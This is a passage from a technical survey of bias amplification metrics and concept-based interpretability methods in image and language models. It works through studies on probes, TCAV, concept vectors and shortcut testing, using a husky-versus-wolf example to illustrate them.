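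Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, make the same point with images of health workers who could be either nurses or doctors. If the data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate classifier labels everyone a nurse, while drawing labels at random according to their probabilities would keep the ratio at two to one. They show that if a model's probabilities are within a small distance δ of the true ones, random draws keep the bias within δ of its level in the data, a guarantee that doesn't hold when the model always chooses the most likely label.

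Taori and Hashimoto also studied what happens when a model's predictions become training data for later models. For imSitu activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women, the data had about 70% women and the first model predicted 90%. They then repeatedly added new images, 80% of them labeled by the model itself, and retrained. After 16 rounds, the model predicted 97% women.

The argument about most likely labels has limits, because the painting calculation describes an ideal classifier and real networks may amplify less. In another of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, a classifier trained on images of which half were dogs also labelled 80% of each new batch, but its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points. They attribute this to an earlier finding that networks that fit their training data perfectly can behave as though they were drawing labels at random,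 even though they output the most likely label.

### When the labels are balanced

If each object appears equally often with women and men, the label association is zero. The original metric is then also zero, because no pair has a training score above one half. In the directional metric, y is 0 for every pair, so only the sum of the changes remains, and the changes cancel. For example, a model that predicts "woman" 10 points too often in cooking images must predict "man" 10 points too rarely. The changes also cancel in the A→T direction when the model picks exactly one activity per image.

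Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give an example of what this can miss. Suppose half of the people cooking are women, but most of the women wear hairnets, most of the men don't, and nobody has labelled hairnets. A model may learn to predict "woman" whenever it sees a hairnet in a kitchen. Both metrics would still be zero.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) measures bias by how accurately a second model, the attacker, can guess gender. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy given only the true object or activity labels (67.72% for COCO and 68.26% for imSitu). Model leakage is its accuracy given the trained model's predictions instead. Because the trained model's mistakes can themselves make gender harder to guess, the paper first adds random errors to the true labels until they are only as accurate as the predictions. Amplification is model leakage minus this adjusted dataset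 leakage. Removing images to balance the data reduced dataset leakage faster than model leakage, and amplification hardly changed.

Leakage depends on how one scores the attacker. An attacker that guesses snow from the label "husky" or "wolf" is most accurate when it always answers "no snow", which is right for 80% of the photographs. The same is true when it guesses from network D's predictions, so leakage measured by accuracy would show no amplification, although D's gap is 16 points wider than the gap in the labels.

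Leakage also has no direction. Directional predictability amplification (DPA), the metric that Tokas and colleagues propose, trains one attacker to guess the true task from the true attribute and another to guess the model's predicted task from the same attribute. (For the other direction, the attackers guess the attribute from the task.) It then calculates

DPA = (model score − data score) / (model score + data score)

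For huskies and wolves, guessing the animal from the snow gives the right answer for 300 + 900 = 1,200 of the 2,000 photographs, or 60%. Network D gets 95% of the photographs right. To match its 5% error rate, random errors are added to 5% of the labels, which lowers the data score to 59%. Guessing D's answers from the snow is right 65% of the time, so DPA is (0.65 − 0.59)/(0.65 + 0.59), or about 0.05.

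Tokas and colleagues tested DPA on COCO images with equal numbers of men and women for each of 12 objects. As they hid more of each person, a vision transformer relied more on the background, including unlabelled objects such as ski poles, to predict gender. DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the directional metric stayed at zero. In a second test, they ranked nine networks by how strongly a gender direction in their activations influenced the predicted activity. DPA gave the same ranking on balanced imSitu data, and on unbalanced data it reversed the order of only two neighbouring networks.

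These results support DPA for detecting hidden cues, but its values are hard to interpret. Because DPA divides by the sum of the two scores, any increase from a data score of zero, however small, gives the maximum of 1. If the score is accuracy, an attacker can get half of a balanced two-way choice right by guessing, so DPA can't exceed one third. DPA also gives only a total for each direction, so opposite changes for cooking and gardening could cancel out.

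The two directional metrics also define unbiased data differently. Tokas and colleagues describe 200 men and 100 women applying for jobs, of whom 50 men and 25 women are hired. DPA shows bias in these data because the four combinations of gender and outcome differ in size. The other directional metric shows none because the hiring rate is 25% for both men and women. Tokas and colleagues recommend this second metric for such cases.

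In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) look for bias in combinations of labels. In imSitu, most people unloading something are men, as are most people indoors, but most people unloading something indoors are women. To test whether models pick up such patterns, they added white corner pixels to images of handwritten digits. Each pixel was equally common in two groups of digits, but when two particular pixels appeared together, the image belonged to the first group 80% of the time. In the trained network's predictions, the figure was 92%. Metrics that considered one pixel at a time measured zero amplification.

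Their metric applies the earlier formulas to every combination of labels and averages the absolute sizes of the changes, so that positive and negative changes don't cancel. In one of their models, changes of 0.61 and −0.60 had produced an overall score of about zero. But with absolute values, attenuation counts the same as amplification, and random error always raises the score, which matters when many of the combinations are rare. The method also can't detect the hairnets, because it counts only what has been labeled.

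### What makes a network amplify more

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created datasets in which they controlled the association exactly. They took standard collections of small images and randomly assigned half of the classes to a positive category and half to a negative one. They then inverted a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones, turning them into photographic negatives. With ε = 0.3, for example, 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones were inverted. Inversion is unrelated to what an image shows and is easy to detect. A network could do so with 100% accuracy in Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 96% in CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They averaged most results over 20 runs and used the directional metric in the A→T direction.

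When ε was 0, there was no association and no amplification. At intermediate values, the networks always amplified the association, generally by more as it grew stronger, until it was nearly perfect. At ε = 0.5, inversion determined the category completely, so the association could not be amplified. The CIFAR-100 networks weakened it, probably because they sometimes failed to recognise inversion.

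The painting calculation helps to explain this pattern. A network that could detect only the inversion would amplify by ½ − ε, or 0.2 when ε is 0.3. A stronger association lowers this ceiling because it leaves less room for error, but it also makes the inversion a more useful cue.

Hall and colleagues then varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 networks, from 8 to 110 layers and from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer. They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, from 0.00001 to 0.01. Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity. They suggest that small networks can learn only the easy cue, while large ones can learn both cues and use inversion to become more confident. Amplification was lowest at a weight decay of 0.00052, while accuracy was highest at 0.00019, so tuning for accuracy alone would not have minimised amplification.

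Hall and colleagues also trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training set. As the training set grew, accuracy always improved, but amplification rose and then fell. They suspect that the networks trained on very little data memorised accidental patterns and failed to learn the association. Low amplification in a poorly trained network is therefore not a good sign.

Overconfidence had a weaker relationship with amplification and can't predict it alone. Hall and colleagues measured overconfidence as the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence has a gap of 10 points on those answers. Among small networks, amplification fell as this gap grew, but among large ones the two rose together. As the training set shrank, overconfidence increased steadily, while amplification rose and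 then fell.

The clearest pattern was in how amplification changed during training. Networks amplified the association strongly at first, when they could recognise inversion but not yet the objects, and less strongly as they learned the objects. Amplification rose slightly each time the learning rate, the size of the training steps, was reduced. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict inversion and the objects were the associated concept, the network attenuated the association early in training.

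In a final experiment, they overlaid two photographs, one showing the class and the other the associated concept, and varied how visible each was. The networks weakened the association when the concept was hard to see and amplified it when the concept was much clearer than the class. This suggests that snow would be a greater problem in distant photographs of huskies, where the animal is small, than in close-ups. All of these experiments used two-way classification and artificial associations, so the curves may have different shapes on other tasks.

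*Men Also Do Laundry* reports that on COCO, a dataset of ordinary photographs, amplification from gender to objects rose with the size of the person in the image, with a correlation of 0.89 for single objects.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), Subramonian, Bell and colleagues use theorems to predict both amplification and attenuation, and compare the predictions with measured values. Their scale separates amplification from attenuation at 1, whereas the metrics above do so at 0, so the figures can't be compared directly.

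*BRIDGE the Gap* shows which errors produce amplification in the automated scoring of English learners. It compares them with other students on five questions from a California science test for eighth-graders. The outcome is whether a student gets the top score. Within each group, the predicted rate of top scores equals the true rate, plus the rate of undeserved top scores (false positives, FP), minus the rate of missed ones (false negatives, FN). The amplification of the gap between the groups is therefore

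(FP for others − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for others)

This is twice the directional score for two groups and one outcome, so the painting example would score 0.5 on this scale. Top-scoring answers from English learners were rare, and the researchers trained their models on only 1% of the available training answers to imitate a small dataset. On the five questions, the models widened the gap by 0.0073 to 0.0156, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the data.

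The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners, and added 20 of the rewritten answers to the training set for each question. Mean amplification fell from 0.0135 to 0.0050 on one question and from 0.0097 to −0.0014 on another, but rose from 0.0156 to 0.0170 on a third. Accuracy hardly changed. Having too few examples seems to be part of the cause, although adding 20 real answers from English learners did not help on the third question either.

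### When the model and the data answer different questions

All of these comparisons assume that the model's inputs resemble its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show what can happen when they don't. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned web images from LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these images with the share in training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, and measured bias as the distance from 50%. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, so the distance rose from 25 to 40 percentage points, an apparent amplification of 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was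 12.57 points.

But on average, 59.5% of the captions stated the person's gender, while none of the prompts did. People mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated it, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender but only 10% of the rest, the same share as in the generated images. So for engineers, the model had reproduced the association found in captions that, like the prompts, did not state gender.

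| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 |

Similar captions also matter because "president" in a random caption often refers to the head of a company or club, while the model usually drew a national leader. When Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts, amplification was minimal.

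Matching the captions therefore removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The rest varied by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Some of it may be real amplification, or the matching may still be imperfect. The analysis changes the explanation for the imbalance, and so the likely remedy, but someone who types only "engineer" still gets images in which 10% of the people are women.

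### Matching the data is not the same as fairness

A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification on every metric here, even if the labels record an injustice. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They compared its predictions for two racial groups at different thresholds for "high risk". Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the groups had very different false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders classified as high risk) at all realistic thresholds.

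The training labels for such programs usually come from arrest records, which also reflect whom the police choose to arrest. A program that reproduces those records can repeat past discrimination without amplifying it. Similarly, Hall and colleagues point out that for any system trained on data in which one group receives a benefit more often, zero amplification requires that group to keep receiving it more often.

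Attenuation isn't always an improvement either. In imSitu, women make up 52% of the people typing. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang point out that a model that predicts fewer women typing would have negative amplification, but could reinforce a stereotype by leaving women out.

Amplification metrics are more useful when the task is to find the correct answer for each image. For open-ended tasks, researchers have to choose a baseline to compare the model with. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT, a language model, fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations. The same set of answers gave a T→A amplification of 0.137 relative to an equal split between the pronouns, 0.037 relative to word counts from Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US employment statistics.

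## Reading associations from a network's internal representations

Networks A and B in the husky example make the same predictions, and only their activations show that B retains information about snow. To find such differences, researchers fill in the association table using activations. They run the network on a probe set, a collection of images that may or may not come from its training data. They record one layer's activations and convert them into a number for each pair of class and concept.

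### Linear probes

A linear probe for snow multiplies each of the layer's activations by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the photograph shows snow. Training the probe requires a probe set labelled for snow, and it adjusts the probe's weights while the network stays fixed. Photographs held out of training show how well the probe works. The probe's average output for each class fills one column of the table. A high average for huskies means that, by the probe's weights, the activations for husky photographs resemble those for snowy ones.

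That average means little unless the probe can detect snow. Accuracy is a poor test of this, since always answering "no snow" is right for 80% of the photographs. A common alternative is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random snowy photograph gets a higher score than a random snowless one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. But a probe that detected only the animal, not the snow, would still score 0.66, because huskies make up 75% of the snowy photographs and only 44% of the others.

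### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether an accurate probe reads a property from the representation or just learns the task from its own training examples. They used ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, and trained probes to pick each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only get the tags right by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

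| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have done so largely by memorising. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

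Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the relevant structure or something spurious, as Barez and colleagues put it, so it doesn't show that the property is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on a random task. Each random tag depends only on the word, so any representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the random tags easy to learn. The paper's own probing method got 74.48% of the random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

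The main worry with a probe for snow is that it detects the animal instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another.

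The equivalent for snow is to shuffle the snow labels among the huskies and, separately, among the wolves. There are still 300 huskies and 100 wolves labelled snowy, so a control probe can reach an AUROC of 0.66 by telling huskies from wolves. If the real probe does clearly better on new photographs, the layer must contain information that separates snowy from snowless pictures of the same kind of animal.

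### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear classifier as a probe to find a direction that represents a concept in a layer's activations. To find the direction for snow, a researcher would collect images of snow and a set of random images, record the layer's activations for both, and train the classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights, scaled to a length of 1, form the concept activation vector (CAV), which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the snow images.

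Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. For an image x, the directional derivative is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations, v is the CAV and h is the function that the rest of the network applies to turn activations into the husky score. Suppose the layer has two units. The husky score rises by 2 for each unit of activation in the first and falls by 1 for each unit in the second, and the snow CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards snow raises the husky score.

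The TCAV score is the share of husky images for which the derivative is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards snow would raise the husky score for 90% of them. The TCAV score depends only on the derivative's sign, so the rise may be tiny. At the last layer before the class scores, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the derivative is the same for every image. A single CAV at this layer therefore gives a TCAV score of 0 or 1, unless the derivative is exactly zero, in which case the score is not meaningful.

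Even a random set of images produces a CAV. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 versions of each CAV, each with a different batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test removed CAVs for dots that had seemed important for recognizing zebras. But the test checks only whether a result is stable, so a CAV that always mixes snow with fur would pass.

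In GoogLeNet and a related network, TCAV found expected associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras. It also found that the "female" concept was highly relevant to aprons, although neither network was trained to predict gender. Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. At level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more common at level 2, and the network did often grade level 1 cases as level 2.

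"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tests TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. The test used four networks, each trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and each with a different proportion of wrong captions. A network that relied on the pictures should still do well when the captions are removed. For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV works for a cue as distinct as a written word, but concepts that often appear together, such as snow and huskies, are harder to separate.

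*Explaining Explainability* (2024) finds that CAVs from different layers may not have the same effect, and that a CAV may be entangled with other concepts and may depend on where its concept appears in the image. A table of TCAV scores therefore needs to give each score's layer and probe set.

### Embedding association tests

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures. Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness pairs the two faster than they pair insects with pleasantness. According to *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), this test inspired the Word Embedding Association Test, which applies the idea to the lists of numbers that represent words. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) describes the version for images, which compares the activations a network produces for different sets of pictures.

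The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each photograph of a husky or wolf, the test calculates

s(x) = average similarity to snowy scenes − average similarity to snowless scenes

The effect size compares the two animals:

d = [mean s(huskies) − mean s(wolves)] / standard deviation of s over all the animals

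If the means are 0.06 and 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, d is 1. With equal numbers of huskies and wolves, d can't exceed 2. A permutation test then shuffles the animals between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) uses this method to test, for example, whether a network places fashion images close to images of women and car images close to images of men.

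A high d means that huskies are closer to snowy scenes than wolves are, relative to how much the photographs vary. If more of the husky photographs contain snow, huskies may be closer only because the network represents the snow in those photographs. To test whether the network has linked the animal itself to snow, the researcher should use photographs of huskies and wolves without snow.

The choice of pictures matters more because there are so few. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists about 200 images for the standard set of 15 image tests. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) found statistically significant "biases" in some categories even in a network with random weights, and treats its results for combinations of attributes as likely false positives. A network with random weights can't have learned a stereotype, so its "biases" must come from the pictures, perhaps their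 colours or backgrounds, or from chance. Running the same test on an untrained network is therefore a useful baseline. The choice of layer also matters, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that the best one depends on the model and how it was trained.

*I-CARE* (2026) studies image generators before and after "unlearning", which is meant to remove a concept from them. For the images from each version, it makes a table of the average similarity for every pair of attribute values, then subtracts one table from the other. Unlike a single effect size, the difference shows which associations have changed.

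### Sparse autoencoder features

Choi and Lim's concept strengths, described earlier, can also fill the table, with one column for each sparse autoencoder latent. A high value means the latent's pattern is strong or widespread in that class's images.

ConceptScope took its latents from CLIP to describe a dataset, so their values don't show what a separate husky classifier has learned. To study the classifier, a researcher would have to train the autoencoder on the classifier's own activations. Even then, a high latent value would show only that the layer encodes the pattern. To test whether the classifier uses it, the researcher could set the latent to zero, reconstruct the activations and see whether the husky score changes. The researcher would also need to check the latent's name, because a latent named "snow" may respond to any white background.

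### Encoded and used associations

A linear probe could probably detect snow fairly well from 512 first-layer units of an untrained network with random weights, even though the network's class scores are meaningless. Each unit computes a weighted sum of pixel values, and snow shifts these sums in a consistent way because it makes the lower part of a photograph brighter.

A researcher could take a network trained to recognise furniture, freeze its weights, and add two alternative final layers that sort huskies from wolves, one using the shape of the head and the other using snow. The frozen layers would produce the same activations for both classifiers, so probes, embedding tests and sparse autoencoders applied to those layers would give identical results. TCAV could give different results because it also depends on how the final layer turns activations into scores.

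One way to test use directly is concept erasure, which removes the information about a concept from the activations. The simplest version removes whatever lies along the concept's direction:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

With the snow CAV (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (2, 1), a · v is 2, so erasing the snow direction changes the activations to (0.8, −0.6). With the same weights as before, the husky score falls from 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 to 2 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2. If erasing the snow direction changes many more answers than erasing random directions, the network uses some information along that direction. That information may not be about snow, because erasing a CAV that mixes snow and fur would remove both. If no answers change, the network may still use snow through another direction. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding such problems in medical imaging, cites evidence that bias directions can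 persist after this kind of removal.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead changed how much a network encodes about a patient's age and measured how its predictions changed. Their networks were trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. A new output added to the second-to-last layer predicted the patient's age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

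They then trained networks with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, and varied how the age output affected the shared layers. Training pushed these layers to encode age when the setting was positive and to lose it when the setting was negative. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, 125 in total, and measured each network's unfairness as the extent to which its true and false positive rates varied with age.

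They did this with three versions of the training data. In the original, patients with effusion were about three years older on average. One altered version widened the age gap to 11.2 years, and the other removed it.

| Training data | Rank correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Wider age gap | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| No age gap | 0.116 | 0.218 |

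A negative correlation means networks that encoded less about age were fairer. This relationship was strong with the wider age gap and absent when there was no gap. Judging fairness only by how well a network encoded age would have been misleading. Among networks with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life with the balanced data and 47% with the wider gap.

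A network can encode an attribute strongly and still be unfair for another reason. In a skin condition classifier, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But varying how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut through age doesn't appear to be the cause, though a p-value this close to 0.05 doesn't rule out a weak effect.

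Shortcut testing can therefore show whether unfairness depends on the encoding, and may also produce a fairer network. But it requires training many networks, so it tests a training method rather than one finished model. Reducing the encoding can also make the network less accurate, as it did for effusion.

### How a concept vector inherits the associations of its probe set

Any of these methods can find an association that comes from the probe set. Suppose that a layer's activations depend only on the animal and the snow, and that changing a wolf to a husky adds a vector g while adding snow adds a vector s. A simple concept vector for snow is the average activation with snow minus the average without it. If the probe set is the original 2,000 photographs, huskies make up 75% of the snowy ones and 43.75% of the others, so the result is

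s + (0.75 − 0.4375)g = s + 0.3125g

In network B, snow has no effect on the scores, so s contributes nothing to the directional derivative. But g raises the husky score, so the derivative is positive for every image. TCAV would give snow the maximum score of 1 for huskies, although the network doesn't use snow. Choosing a probe set with the same share of huskies among snowy and snowless photographs removes the g term.

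A linear classifier's weights may avoid this problem if snow is easy to detect, because the animal then adds no useful information. If snow is hard to detect, the classifier can do better by also using the animal. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher studied this kind of shortcut in concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict labelled concepts and then use those to predict the class. These networks are trained on concept labels, but a probe trained on correlated labels can take the same shortcut.

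They generated sets of 10,000 images, each showing two to four 3D shapes, and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a many-sided ball) appeared together. They then tested the networks on images in which the two shapes appeared independently. Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data, because the network had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the harder one. When the two always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere.

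Accuracy sometimes also fell on shapes outside the correlation. When cubes and toruses always appeared together, accuracy was 44.0% on cubes and 77.2% on cylinders. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21.1 percentage points, which suggests that the shared layers had failed to learn features that cubes and cylinders have in common.

An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem, because it has the same correlation as the training set. Heidemann and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain exactly one. For the snow probe, that means checking wolves in snow and huskies without snow separately. They also removed concepts from images. When they erased a bird's bill, a network still predicted properties of the bill with high confidence, and it predicted two of them even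 when they erased the head.

Giving more weight to images with only one of the two correlated concepts raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94. This can't work when the concepts always appear together, because no image contains only one of them.

### How much the choice of probe set matters

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) changed only the probe set and kept the same network, which sorted pictures into 365 kinds of scene. They calculated CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two standard labelled collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The classifiers behind the CAVs detected the concepts reasonably well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. For comparison, two random directions in a 512-dimensional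 space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative.

The differences also affected which concepts seemed to matter. When a simpler method predicted the network's answers from the concept labels, dogs appeared important for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences like this explain the conflicting results. A third method names individual units after the concepts that activate them. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the two collections, including one named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

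They recommend a probe set that resembles the training data. This makes sense for describing how the network behaves on such data, but it also brings in the associations that the comparison is supposed to test. Where possible, researchers should use both a balanced probe set, which is better for separating snow from huskies, and a representative one, which is better for estimating how often the two occur together in practice.

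Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median average precision, adjusted for base rates, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For example, one method explained "bathroom" using concepts that included toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. A network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a toilet if toilets are harder to recognise. Each method was tested on only one network, so the size of these effects may differ on other networks.

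### Pattern-based vectors

Two CAVs for the same concept can also differ because of how classifiers work. Suppose one unit responds to snow and to glare from the sun, while another responds only to glare. A classifier detects snow best by subtracting the second unit from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). But adding snow to a photograph changes only the first unit, so the actual snow direction is (1, 0). If the husky score depends only on the second unit and falls as glare increases, a step along (1, −1) raises the score. TCAV would then wrongly indicate that snow affects the husky score, which depends only on glare.

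*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classifier's weights with a pattern-based CAV. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. If glare is equally common with and without snow, it cancels out in the subtraction, and the CAV is (1, 0). In a two-dimensional simulation of a model that did not use the concept, the pattern-based CAV correctly showed no effect, while the classifier-based CAV gave results that depended on the direction of the irrelevant signal.

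Measuring this in real networks requires knowing the true direction. To find it, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to skin images and brightened hand X-rays, then compared each image's activations before and after the change. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings or beak. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than classifier-based CAVs, although classifier-based CAVs were better at detecting whether a concept was present.

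The cartoon birds also provided a test of TCAV. Because the other parts varied at random, a network had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should differ from the neutral value of 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs produced the largest possible difference in VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18. Classifier-based CAVs also did so in ResNet18 but produced smaller differences in the other two networks.

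Better directions also helped to correct a network. In one experiment, the researchers put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in the training set, so that VGG16 learned to use them. When every test image had a timestamp, the network's accuracy was 28%. Further training that penalised sensitivity to the timestamp direction raised this to 37% with the best classifier-based CAV and 69% with the pattern-based one. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 82% to 80%. The pattern-based CAV's advantage was much smaller in a vision transformer, where accuracy with timestamps rose from 67% to 72% with the classifier-based CAV and 73% with the pattern-based one.

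Pattern-based CAVs don't solve the problem of co-occurring concepts. The vector s + 0.3125g above is such a difference of averages, and it includes the husky direction because huskies co-occur with the concept in the probe set. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. For now, it makes sense to use a classifier to detect a concept and a pattern-based CAV with a balanced probe set to find its direction.

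### Testing TCAV on doctors and nurses

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five networks to distinguish doctors from nurses. They varied the gender mix of the doctors in the training images and always gave the nurses the reverse mix. They started from AlexNet, an older image classifier, and froze its convolutional layers, so they could use the same CAVs for all five networks. As in the furniture example, a probe on those layers would give the same result for each network, whatever its bias.

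The table shows the gap in accuracy between men and women, and the TCAV scores as percentages.

| Men to women among doctors in training | 1:0 | 3:1 | 1:1 | 1:3 | 0:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap (points) | 19.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 25.9 |
| TCAV score of "men" for doctor | 100 | 96 | 89 | 58 | 62 |
| TCAV score of "women" for doctor | 54 | 57 | 82 | 91 | 94 |
| TCAV score of "men" for nurse | 98 | 93 | 90 | 60 | 61 |
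| TCAV score of "women" for nurse | 56 | 57 | 84 | 92 | 98 |
| Average difference between "men" and "women" | 44.0 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 32.5 | 34.5 |

The scores for men and women differed only slightly for the balanced network and by a large amount for the others, so TCAV detected the bias. It was much worse at measuring the size of the bias. The difference was 37.5 points for the 3:1 mix and 34.5 points when all the doctors were women, although the accuracy gap was seven times larger in the second case. One reason may be that TCAV counts how many derivatives are positive and ignores how large they are.

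The scores also don't show which class the concept favours. In the network trained on only male doctors, the TCAV score for "men" was almost the same for doctors and nurses. One would expect "men" to raise the score for doctors and lower it for nurses, because the network got 81.0% of male doctors right but only 57.0% of male nurses.

Tong and Kagal also trained networks on basketball and volleyball players, varying gender and jersey colour, and reported the same general trends. Their concept images for gender showed mostly white people, which raised the scores for volleyball but not for basketball because the vectors partly measured race. An earlier attempt with a standard collection of faces worked poorly because those pictures were cropped to the head, while the other images showed the whole body. Both problems came from the concept images, and a reader could not detect either from the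 final scores.

### Finding biases from a network's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for biases without concept labels. They cut images into patches and break the patches' activations down into a small number of directions, ten per class in their main experiments. As with a sparse autoencoder, each direction may correspond to something recognisable. Then, for each mistake the network makes on a separate set of images, they calculate which small change to the activations would make the right answer more likely. If the network relies on water to recognise waterbirds, this change should add the water direction when the network has missed a waterbird in an image without water, and remove it when the network has mistaken a landbird near water for a waterbird. Directions that regularly follow this pattern get a high bias score.

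The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds and CelebA, training ten networks on each. In both training sets, the known bias had a correlation of 0.95 with the class. They then used the absolute phi coefficient, averaged over the statistically significant pairs, to check whether directions with bias scores above 0.55 were active in images with the known attribute.

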